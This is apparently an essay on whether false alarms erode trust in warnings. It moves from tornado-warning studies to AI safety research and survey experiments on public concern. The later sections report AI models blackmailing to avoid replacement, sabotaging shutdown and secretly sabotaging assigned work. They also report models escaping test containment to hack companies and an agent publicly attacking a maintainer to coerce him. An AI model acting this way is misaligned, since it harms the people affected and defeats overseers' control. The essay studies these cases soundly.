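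Trainor and colleagues found the same pattern. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (very frequent), 65% of their respondents rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings in most of the areas were false alarms. When the researchers controlled for other factors, a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict these ratings, but people who trusted their local weather providers more reported fewer false alarms. The ratings also didn't predict whether people took action.

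This is a problem for the matching view, which depends on *perceived* reliability. If Trainor and colleagues are right, the actual false alarm rate affects people's behaviour without affecting what they believe the rate to be. In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, people who reported more false alarms were slightly *more* likely to have taken action, the opposite of what the matching view predicts. Each extra point on the 100-point scale was associated with about 0.8% higher odds of having acted.

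### Frequency is not reliability

Part of the puzzle comes from the questions in both studies, which were about how frequent false alarms were, not what share of warnings were false. Someone whose county has had two warnings in the past year, both false, could reasonably say that false alarms are rare there, even though the false-alarm ratio is 100%.

Lim and colleagues also asked how accurate tornado alerts were, and the answers support this reading. The average rating was about 65 out of 100. People's accuracy ratings were almost unrelated to their false alarm ratings, with correlations of 0.08 and 0.03. If people had been thinking of the shares of warnings that were true and false, those who gave a high figure for one should have given a low figure for the other.

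This may also explain why people who reported more false alarms took more action. People who follow the weather closely notice more warnings, including false ones, and are probably also more willing to take shelter. If so, the frequency rating partly measures attention to warnings.

The accuracy rating is closer to perceived reliability, and, as expected, people who gave higher ratings were more likely to have taken action. The odds were about 17% to 19% higher for every ten points on the scale. Under matching, the effect would be much larger. A matcher whose belief rises from 60% to 70% also responds 70% of the time instead of 60%, which increases the odds of responding by 56%. However, a single survey rating is a rough measure of belief, which makes the relationship look weaker than it is.

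The surveys never properly measured the belief that the matching view depends on, so they don't refute it. They suggest that an engineer or forecaster can't predict the public's response from the official record alone.

### What the public calls a false alarm

People may also know perfectly well that most warnings bring no tornado and still not call those warnings false alarms. Trainor and colleagues asked their respondents to describe what a false alarm is, and sorted the answers into six groups:

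| Respondents' description of a false alarm | Share |
|---|---|
| A reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen | 41.1% |
| A warning given without good reason, by mistake or dishonestly | 35.2% |
| Don't know, or no meaningful answer | 8.5% |
| A test or malfunction, such as a siren set off by accident | 6.8% |
| Nothing happened, with no further detail | 6.1% |
| There is no such thing | 2.3% |

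Only the first description is close to the official definition. Someone who thinks a false alarm requires carelessness or a lie would not count a warning for a rotating storm that produced no tornado as one.

Other definitions lead people to count more false alarms than the weather service does. Lim and colleagues cite interviews in the South in which residents counted any watch, warning or siren as a false alarm if no tornado was clearly present. A watch only means that conditions favour tornadoes, so by that standard even a correct watch is usually a false alarm.

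Differences in how people define a false alarm could hide a real link between the false alarm record and what people believe about it, but they don't easily explain why the ratings are so low. If the ratings were low because people counted only unjustified warnings, those who defined false alarms that way should have given the lowest ratings. In the raw correlations, their ratings were slightly higher. In the regression they were lower, which Trainor and colleagues found difficult to interpret.

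The timing of the interviews may matter more, because most respondents had been near a real tornado within the previous month. Trainor and colleagues acknowledge that a recent tornado may have lowered the ratings. This would happen if people give extra weight to recent alarms.

### Learning without knowing it

People can also learn from experience without being able to describe what they have learned. A parent who has carried sleepy children to the basement five times for nothing may be slower to get up the sixth time, yet have no idea what percentage of warnings are false. This would fit Trainor and colleagues' finding that people's behaviour tracked the actual false alarm rate even though their beliefs about that rate did not.

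However, most people have very little experience of tornado warnings to learn from. The counties in the surveys by Lim and colleagues averaged 12 to 13 warnings in five years, and a typical household received fewer because each warning covers only part of a county. A household in the Southeast might take decades to receive 100 warnings, the number of practice trials the students had in the chemical-plant experiments.

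Neighbours could account for some of this effect. If long-standing residents ignore the siren, newcomers may copy them without ever having heard a false alarm. In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, 443 people who had not acted said nobody else was acting, and 868 said a previous experience had suggested they were not in danger. Only 459 said they had not believed the alert was accurate. Some people may therefore treat their experience as evidence about their own safety rather than the forecaster's reliability.

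But if unconscious learning or local custom had a strong effect, the larger study should have found it too. It found no effect, which counts against both explanations.

### Places with poor warnings differ in other ways

Something else about an area could also raise both its false-alarm ratio and its tornado deaths. In the Southeast, for example, the counties studied by Lim and colleagues had very high false-alarm ratios, and most American tornado deaths occur in the region, partly because so many people there live in mobile homes. Liu, Egnoto and Lim (2019) note in *How Mobile Home Residents Understand and Respond to Tornado Warnings* that mobile home residents are more likely to die in tornadoes than people in fixed homes. If a regression doesn't fully account for housing, its estimate of the effect of false alarms will include some deaths caused by flimsy homes.

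Differences in how people respond are less likely to explain the higher risk in mobile homes. Lim and colleagues found that mobile-home residents were about as likely as anyone else to have taken action, and that they rated false alarms as slightly less frequent than people in fixed homes did (36 versus 40).

Remote areas may have a similar problem. Holiday, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Possible Influences on National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, examined all 2,010 tornado warnings from 2018 and found that a smaller share were confirmed in sparsely populated areas. One possible reason is that some tornadoes there go unseen, so the weather service counts correct warnings as false. NOAA also cites research showing a higher false-alarm ratio more than 150 km from the nearest radar, where forecasters can't see a storm's lower levels clearly and may warn on weaker evidence. If people in such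 places also live further from a hospital or a sturdy shelter, more of them could die even if everyone heeded the warnings.

The time of day could have the same effect. Night-time tornadoes strike when people are asleep, and if witnesses confirm fewer tornadoes in the dark, areas with many night-time storms will appear to have more false alarms. Researchers can correct for this more easily than for differences in housing, because they can compare tornadoes that struck at the same hour.

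Confounding of this kind can explain the puzzle without any hidden learning, since it would link the ratio to deaths or sheltering even if nobody noticed the false alarms. It is probably the best explanation for Trainor and colleagues' result, because their 17 events differed so much. It is harder to say how much of the casualty result it explains. Simmons and Sutter studied far more tornadoes and accounted for their strength, but a lasting difference between regions could bias their result under every method they tried for calculating the ratio.

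There is another reason to expect a small effect if people weigh the burden of responding against the chance of a tornado. When the local false alarm ratio is 90% instead of 70%, the chance that a warning is correct is 10% instead of 30%. Only people whose threshold for responding falls between those two chances should change what they do. False tornado warnings may lead to some deaths, but the evidence for this is weaker than the casualty estimates alone suggest.

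Lim and colleagues advise forecasters to issue a tornado warning when in doubt. This is reasonable if false alarms have little effect on behaviour, but by Simmons and Sutter's estimates, the extra false alarms would cancel the benefit.

### Data that would settle the question

The most useful data would show which warnings each household received. Iowa Environmental Mesonet's *IEM Cow (NWS Storm Based Warning Verification)* is a public, unofficial archive of warnings and storm reports since June 2005. Researchers could use warning maps to find homes just inside and just outside the boundary of an earlier false alarm. These neighbours live in similar houses and face nearly the same danger, but only those inside the boundary should have received the false alarm. If a later warning covers both groups and fewer people in the false-alarm group take shelter, that would be good evidence of a cry-wolf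 effect.

Within days of the later warning, researchers would have to ask people in both groups what they did. They should also ask how many of the last ten warnings people think were followed by a tornado, which would measure perceived reliability directly. The National Severe Storms Laboratory already collects similar answers. Its *2025 In a Flash* (2025) reports more than 480 survey responses, gathered after tornadoes that year, on how people receive, understand, trust and respond to severe weather information. But with 480 people split evenly between two groups, a study could reliably detect a gap in sheltering only if it were at least about 13 percentage points. Detecting a gap of five points would take about 3,200 people.

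Casualty records could provide a second test. Bewley and colleagues found large differences in warning performance between local offices, even those with similar numbers of tornadoes. If false alarms lead to more deaths, deaths in warned tornadoes of a given strength should have fallen most after 2011 in the areas where the false-alarm ratio fell most. The comparison should cover only tornadoes with a warning, because forecasters became more cautious about issuing warnings and more tornadoes went without one.

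The weather service has not collected the data it would need to answer this question. Bewley and colleagues found that it had no measurements of how the public responds to tornado warnings. In its May 2025 reply, NOAA agreed to assess how its communication about tornado warnings affects what people do, and offered to test a measure based on loss of life.

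## Do alarm experiments apply to the audience of AI safety research?

Nobody can count how many warnings about misaligned AI were false, as forecasters do with tornado warnings, but some commentators think the audience has already heard too many false alarms. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, has said that AI safety advocates have a crying-wolf problem, because people discount their predictions as new systems keep coming out and the world doesn't end.

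### The charge of crying wolf

Researchers publish an alarming result, newspapers report it, and other researchers then find that it means less than it seemed to. If audiences remember these results as false alarms, they should believe the next one less, as Breznitz's participants feared a second shock less after he had cancelled the first.

Critics often cite the blackmail experiments. Headlines said that an AI system would use blackmail to avoid being removed, and someone mentioned the experiments in Congress. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, most of the coverage did not stress that the researchers had repeatedly tried to make the model commit blackmail.

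In July 2025, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute compared many tests of this kind to 1970s studies in which scientists read too much into anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language. They complained of missing hypotheses, missing control conditions and exaggerated interpretations. David Sacks, then Donald Trump's chief adviser on AI, said the critique showed that the method was "effectively designed to grab headlines".

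Sacks went further in a 2026 interview described in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*. He said the researchers had revised their prompt more than 200 times, until blackmail was "really the only logical result", and that the model was following instructions rather than scheming. He called the study irresponsible and said nobody had seen this behaviour "in the wild" a year later.

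In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue more carefully that research on misalignment is vital but that many of its conclusions go beyond the evidence. In one study, models sabotaged their shutdown mechanism even when the prompt told them to allow shutdown. The researchers interpreted this as self-preservation, but others later traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task.

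Some of the numbers also depend heavily on the scoring method. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same model answers using different automated judges and cut-offs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, after which 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A similar figure from a model trained on harmful data would therefore be weak evidence that the harmful content had an effect.

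Gupta and colleagues warn that repeated overclaiming erodes the safety community's credibility, but they experimented only on models and didn't test how audiences respond. *Below the Surface* (2026) argues that science in general loses public trust when it repeatedly promises imminent revolutions that don't happen, but it doesn't measure the loss either. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), an essay for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Ioan Marc Jones accuses the industry of raising alarms to advertise its products and journalists of repeating them unchecked.

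### What defenders of the research reply

Anthropic opened its report on the blackmail experiments by noting that they were controlled simulations with fictional people, and it published the code so that others could check the results. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the study, said its discussion put the simulated setting "front-and-centre" and that researchers don't necessarily deserve the blame when others misinterpret their results.

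The results also fit poorly with the claim that blackmail was the only logical response. With the prompt that led Claude Opus 4 to blackmail in nearly every run, GPT-4o did so in 15% of runs and Llama 4 Maverick in none. A small addition to the prompt raised Llama's rate to 12%. Anthropic found no misalignment when models faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, pointed out that a model could always accept being replaced.

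Sacks is right, however, that such figures don't show how often models would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Disclosure also helps only people who read past the headline. Lynch told Transformer that he wanted to educate people with a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible", and a shocking demonstration probably reaches more people than the note explaining its conditions.

Defenders also say that critics rarely name a specific failed prediction. Calling for a pause or regulation is different from predicting disaster without it. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't fail before 2043. When OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-2 model in 2019, it was worried about misinformation and other misuse, not extinction. This is a reasonable defence of the researchers' record, but it doesn't show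 what audiences have learned, because people decide for themselves what counts as a false alarm.

Another reply is that waiting for strong evidence could be a mistake if missing a real danger is much worse than raising a false alarm. Gupta and colleagues accept this as a reason to act on weak evidence, but not to describe it as strong.

### Five laboratory conditions

In a typical alarm experiment, one device repeats the same alarm, and participants soon see whether it was true. The danger stays equally common, participants see every alarm, and a wrong response costs them points. AI research meets few of these conditions for any of its audiences:

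| Laboratory condition | Legislator | Journalist | Member of the public | Fellow researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source repeats the same alarm | No, many groups warn of different dangers | No, though a few sources recur | No, but separate warnings may blur together | Partly, when one group reuses a method |
| Each outcome appears at once | No | No | No | Partly, when others retest a finding |
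| The base rate is stable | No | No | No | No, but they can test each new model |
| The person sees the whole record | No, mostly briefings and hearings | Partly, with a bias towards striking results | No, mostly headlines | Mostly for published work, not for companies' private data |
| A wrong response costs the person something | Yes, but often years later | Some reputation | Usually very little | Time and reputation |

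Warnings about AI come from companies, government institutes, universities and campaigners, and concern anything from blackmail to extinction, but people may still treat them as a single series. Jones's list of failed claims about technology includes Bill Gates's prediction that spam would disappear and Mark Zuckerberg's plans for the metaverse, neither of which concerns misaligned models. Breznitz found that a false alarm weakened people's response to a new threat more when the two threats were similar, so the harm from one overblown study should spread further among people who see all AI warnings as alike. Researchers distinguish more finely between studies. The UK institute's critique praised the control condition in a 2024 study led by Ryan Greenblatt, though Greenblatt still felt that people were lumping his work in with the rest.

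#### Outcomes without a date

A demonstration usually shows what a model did in a test and doesn't forecast an event by a certain date. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, explains that a forecast needs a clearly defined event and that a date adds a further claim. He discusses Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, who warned that AI's own developers think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. If newspapers drop the "could", they turn a warning about a possibility into a forecast that will visibly fail if people are still alive in 2030.

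Audiences may also set their own deadlines, as many Californians did after scientists reported that land along a fault had risen. Sacks did something similar when he treated a year without real cases as evidence against the blackmail study, which had given no date.

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests. If no later model ever blackmails anyone, some people will conclude there was never a danger. Many concluded this about the Y2K bug, although programmers had spent years fixing it.

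Researchers get faster feedback than other audiences because they can check whether a finding holds up without waiting to see whether a disaster follows. The shutdown study became at least partly a false alarm for researchers once others found a simpler explanation for its results, but most other people never heard that explanation.

#### A changing danger and a partial record

Participants in the chemical-plant experiments could learn how reliable their alarm was because the share of faulty containers stayed the same. AI models change every few months and differ from each other. Lynch and colleagues simulated an AI laboratory in which the model objected to an experiment it had to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 took covert action in one, while ten other models did nothing covert in 200 runs. The researchers tailored the scenario to some of the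 models, so they caution against ranking the models by these figures.

Developers are also giving models more permissions, which raises the harm that a given flaw could do. Suppose a test works like the warning light in the chemical plant. If the share of models with a dangerous flaw rose from 5% to 33%, the reliability of its alarms would rise from 10% to 50%, even though the test had not improved. Someone who ignored the new alarms because the old ones were false would be relying on an outdated record.

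Most people also see only part of that record. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures, which is a sensible way to find problems but doesn't show readers how often models behave well. People who read about the blackmail but not the criticism have no reason to think they heard a false alarm. A cry-wolf effect is therefore more likely among journalists and legislative staff who follow the field closely enough to hear both. Even for tornadoes, where an official record exists, residents' beliefs about false alarms barely reflected it.

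The public can also learn from using AI, and someone who uses a chatbot every day without trouble will have hundreds of safe experiences. Erev, Aharonov Majar and colleagues observe in *Warning* that people who decide from experience are not sensitive enough to rare outcomes. Uneventful use could therefore make people less worried about AI even if no researcher had ever raised a false alarm.

#### What a wrong response costs

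A participant who answers a false alarm loses points immediately. A researcher who pursues a spurious finding may lose months of work, and a journalist who exaggerates one may do some harm to their reputation. Legislators who pass a needless law, or fail to pass a necessary one, may not see the consequences until they have left office. Most members of the public can do little about a warning except worry, talk about it or vote.

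The response threshold should therefore depend on the action someone is considering. Gupta and colleagues propose something similar for policy. They think evidence of what a model did in a test can justify monitoring and further research. Evidence that the behaviour reliably causes harmful effects in plausible real use makes a stronger case for restricting a model. They reserve evidence about causes for the most demanding safety arguments, such as those that must still hold when conditions change. A legislator who reasoned this way might ignore ten demonstrations when considering a ban, but act on the first when considering a low-burden rule that companies must report incidents.

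### Checking the finding or judging the source

The chemical-plant students rarely ignored an unreliable alarm when they could check it. AI researchers can also check warnings, by rerunning Anthropic's published code or reading all 240 transcripts of the sabotage scenario. But this is slower and less certain than checking a heat image, as the students did, and researchers with too many findings to examine may start skipping the checks, like the busiest students.

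Journalists and legislators can consult independent experts, but most people can only judge who is giving the warning. When OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its models had hacked another company, the computer scientist John Thickstun said that investors hear the company's stories about danger as stories about power. The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describing the extinction story as one that the AI industry itself has imposed.

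Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He adds that the company leaders who now give these warnings also gave them before they had AI companies.

This dispute is about motives, and alarm experiments provide little evidence about it. Someone who thinks companies profit from fear has a reason to doubt even their first warning. A true alarm might not remove that doubt, because a company that exaggerates for profit can still sometimes be right.

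### Were the 2026 incidents true alarms?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test had escaped from an offline environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's staff had not directed the attack and did not notice it for several days, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) explains that the models were trying to get the answers to the test.

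Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found three incidents among about 141,000 test runs, and later a fourth. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

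Whether these were true alarms depends on what the earlier warnings were about. If researchers were warning that AI models might do real damage against their developers' wishes, the incidents confirm their warnings. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) describes a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who had warned of such dangers. Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, called the hack a "wake-up call".

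The blackmail study gave a narrower warning that a model might act against its own employer to avoid replacement or protect a goal. The Claude incidents don't confirm that. The models were doing hacking exercises with some safeguards switched off, and the prompts wrongly told them they had no internet access. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to evade oversight.

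In a closer case, an autonomous AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains a software library, to pressure him into changing his mind after he rejected its code. Lynch and colleagues call this a real-world warning sign. The attack was an attempt at coercion outside any test, so it weakens Sacks's argument that nothing of the kind happens in real use. It wasn't blackmail in the usual sense, because the agent published the attack instead of threatening to.

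Even Anthropic, which had the transcripts, changed its interpretation of its first three incidents. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Ross McKerchar, of the security firm Sophos, similarly read them as failures of containment. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

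Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. Faulty containment can't fully explain this incident either, because testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

These disagreements matter for anyone who tries to apply the research on recovery. Take someone who has dismissed five earlier demonstrations as false alarms and who, counting every alarm equally, now thinks that 14% of such warnings are true. The same news could move that estimate in different directions:

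| How the person counts the news | New estimate of reliability |
|---|---|
| Five true alarms (OpenAI's hack and Anthropic's four incidents) | 50% |
| One true alarm | 25% |
| One more false alarm | 13% |

People who run such tests did respond. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that AI laboratories and security firms began to reconsider how they test advanced models, and Anthropic added tests for the behaviour it had missed. Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory independent safety testing, and the White House was monitoring the Hugging Face incident, according to Revell's *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

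Others drew different conclusions or weren't persuaded. Days after the hack became public, many technology companies signed a letter urging the US government not to ban AI models that anyone can download. In October, Jones still listed loss of control among the fears that had not come to pass. These reactions suggest that a true alarm is less likely to restore belief when people can disagree about whether it was true. They don't show how much anyone's opinion changed, since most of these people had probably taken a position on AI before July.

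### People who hear only one warning

Many people will hear about a particular AI finding once and never learn what came of it. They have no track record to judge it by, so they may rely on what they expect of warnings in general.

Horne and Nevo (2025), in *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, studied something similar by putting warning labels on news headlines, including some that didn't deserve them. Across three experiments with 1,313 people in total, people relied on the labels when deciding which news to trust, even when the labels were wrong. Horne and Nevo suggest that most labels people have seen before were placed by humans and were correct, so people learn to follow labels and keep doing so where labels are less accurate.

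If that is right, a first warning about AI gets credibility from other warnings, such as those from doctors or weather forecasters. A few overblown AI studies should then do little immediate damage among people who don't follow the field. But the habit depends on most warnings being correct, so a long run of wrong ones could eventually break it.

Distrust of the source doesn't cancel the effect of a label either. *Online misinformation warning labels work despite distrust of fact-checkers* (2024) reports 21 experiments in which labels reduced belief in posts marked as false, even among people who strongly distrusted fact-checkers. According to The Psychologist, the labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 30% overall, but only 12.9% among people with no trust in fact-checkers.

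Both results concern doubting a headline, which requires no effort or sacrifice. Supporting a law that could slow down a large industry is a much bigger step. The label studies are therefore better evidence about whether people will take an AI warning seriously at first than about what they will do afterwards.

### Which findings carry over

Of the experimental findings, the value of cross-checking probably applies best to the audience of AI safety research, at least to researchers, because critics of misalignment research have mostly asked for better experiments. The UK institute's researchers said they wanted more rigour because they took the risks seriously. Another disappointing study is therefore more likely to make researchers demand better evidence than to make them stop paying attention.

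The cost-weighing results should apply fairly well to legislators, but only as a general guide. A poor record of warnings should reduce support for expensive measures sooner than support for cheap ones. Nobody can calculate the threshold, because the harm a law would prevent is so uncertain.

A modest cry-wolf effect is plausible among journalists and legislative staff, because they hear both the alarms and the corrections, though much less often than participants in an experiment do. Its size is mostly guesswork. The drop was only about 8% in the ten-season climate game, but those warnings came with a stated probability, which AI demonstrations usually lack.

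The finding that an average can hide two opposite habits may also apply to the public. A poll could show steady concern about AI even if some people had begun ignoring all warnings while others had become more worried. Pollsters would have to question the same people repeatedly to detect this.

Probability matching hardly applies to warnings about AI. It occurs when people face a long series of similar alarms and respond to about the same share of them as are true. No audience has had such a series of warnings about AI, or an agreed estimate of their reliability. For most of the public, trust in the source and expectations about warnings in general probably matter more than the number of past errors. Survey experiments that show people warnings about AI can test this more directly than experiments with a simulated chemical plant.

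## What survey experiments show about AI warnings and public concern

Many people already worry about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls in which about 60% say they are concerned about losing control of AI, a share that has held steady. The Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025 and found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. But people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

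Polls like these can't show whether false alarms have made people worry less. If false alarms had reduced worry while more capable models increased it, the two effects could cancel out and leave the share at 60%. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to different messages.

### Headlines and articles

Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, about six in seven of them American and the rest British.

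One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups differed in what they read about and not in how it was written. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The headlines about existential risk changed the ratings as follows:

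| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the two effects in the first row and the +0.18 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and all three are small. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one participant in four moving up one step on the five-point scale. The drop of 0.42 was close to significant and would have supported the critics, but it did not recur in the third and largest study. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

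This is mildly reassuring for anyone who thinks that each frightening warning reduces the audience's concern about later ones. But it doesn't test the cry-wolf effect, because participants read all the warnings in one sitting and didn't learn whether earlier ones had come true.

Longer texts seem to change opinions more than short ones. In an experiment that Georgia State University funded in May 2024, about 3,000 Americans read a definition of AI, and some then read a mock news article of roughly 400 words about its benefits or its risks. The article about risks lowered people's ratings of AI's likely effect on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points. The article about benefits raised the ratings by 0.40 points and barely changed support for regulation. Bingaman and colleagues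 had earlier tested a single sentence, shown with images, warning that AI could end humanity. Of those who received it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who received no message.

But the survey ended early for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to skip and finished with 1,330 people, against 829 and 877 in the other two groups, so the experiment compares fairly careful readers with a more mixed group. The comparison between the two articles, which showed a gap of 1.2 points, is sounder because both groups went through the same filter. The filter is a more serious problem for studying false alarms, because people who have grown tired of warnings are likely to skim them, and the survey dropped people who skimmed.

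### Deadlines and everyday dangers

In March 2024, Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs, from software engineer to nurse. One group read that this AI would arrive in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. A fourth group read no forecast.

According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the forecasts together made people slightly more worried about losing work to automation, but only the 2060 forecast had a significant effect on its own. None of the dates had much effect on when people expected job losses, or on their support for retraining programmes or a universal basic income. Menon and Zhang concluded that Americans' beliefs about automation are hard to change.

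That may be too strong. With about 610 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only changes of at least about eight percentage points in support for a policy. A significant effect for 2060 also doesn't show that a distant date worries people more than a near one. The safer conclusion is that a near date did not worry people noticeably more.

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have seemed more credible. If so, people discount some warnings just because they seem implausible, before the source has any track record. Readers can see a forecast for 2026 fail decades before they could check one for 2060. If the distant date persuades people at least as well, forecasters who care about their credibility have a reason to prefer it, regardless of the evidence.

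Trippenbach and his co-authors, from the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, asked which dangers would move people to act. They say they want the public to press for regulation. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, but ranked fourth of six themes among 18- to 24-year-olds.

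Because people only compared messages with each other, the test can't show whether an extinction message raises or lowers concern compared with no message. Even a message that came last could raise concern, as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor result, none of which involves false alarms: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. If these explanations are right, it would be hard to mobilise people with warnings of extinction even if no warning about AI had ever been wrong.

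Trippenbach and colleagues also point to internet searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through several famous open letters and an international summit. Searches rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. This fits their argument about concrete harms, but one jump in searches is weak evidence for it.

### Newcomers and a real incident

People who have followed the debate about AI for years have heard more warnings than newcomers, so a cry-wolf effect should be easier to find among them. A survey at Harvard in March 2026 allows a rough comparison of the two groups. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk based on his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him and raised objections. About 180 people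 came, and 89 of them answered the same survey questions before and after.

They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that nobody gets much in the companies' way. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much people had heard before:

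| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again, which could explain this result without warning fatigue. The estimates from before the talk are better evidence about fatigue. Familiar attendees started with about the same estimates as newcomers, so years of warnings had not obviously made them less worried.

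People who had tired of hearing about AI risk probably would not have come to Soares's talk. Before he spoke, 93% of the 89 people who answered both surveys already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. There was no comparison group, and another 40 people answered only the first survey. If they left because they were unconvinced, the true change was smaller. Soares also co-wrote both the book and the study. The survey shows little more than that an hour of argument can change the views of interested newcomers immediately afterward.

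Engagious, a research firm, came closer to testing the effect of a true alarm. In summer 2026 it held focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions to a script as they heard it. In July the script said that catastrophic risks deserved concern because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

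By August more details had emerged of how OpenAI's models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the hack, which most participants had not heard about. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants stopped seeing warnings of future dangers as fearmongering, and many were horrified.

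The hack may not fully explain the result, because the script changed in other ways too. The August version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it called AI "dehumanizing" where the July version said AI was making people dumber. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or who paid for the research. Participants also heard only one account of an event that experts interpret differently. Still, the result suggests that a true alarm might restore belief partly by giving people something to judge besides the person giving the warning, which should matter most to those who distrust that person.

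The July groups supported all six safety measures Engagious described, including incident reports and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Similarly, worry rose slightly in Menon and Zhang's experiment, but support for policy did not. A run of false alarms about catastrophe could therefore make people believe less in the danger without reducing support for safety laws much.

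### Do people blame a warner who was wrong?

False alarms may also affect the people who give warnings. Someone who expects to look foolish if nothing happens may keep quiet. *Crying wolf: Warning about societal risks can be reputationally risky* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) examined this fear in ten studies with 5,342 participants.

In the first study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a very dangerous new virus emerging within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. The money would be wasted if the virus never appeared. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness to warn averaged 4.56 if the public would know their name and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous.

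The fear was greater for unlikely disasters. In another study, participants imagined warning of a storm. Some were told it had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others that it had a 99% chance of killing one million. The expected number of deaths is almost the same, but the first warning will very probably look like a false alarm. Participants giving that warning were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous. Similarly, 500 AI researchers worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely but major danger from AI than for warning of a likely, smaller one, even though the study described the two as equally important to prepare for.

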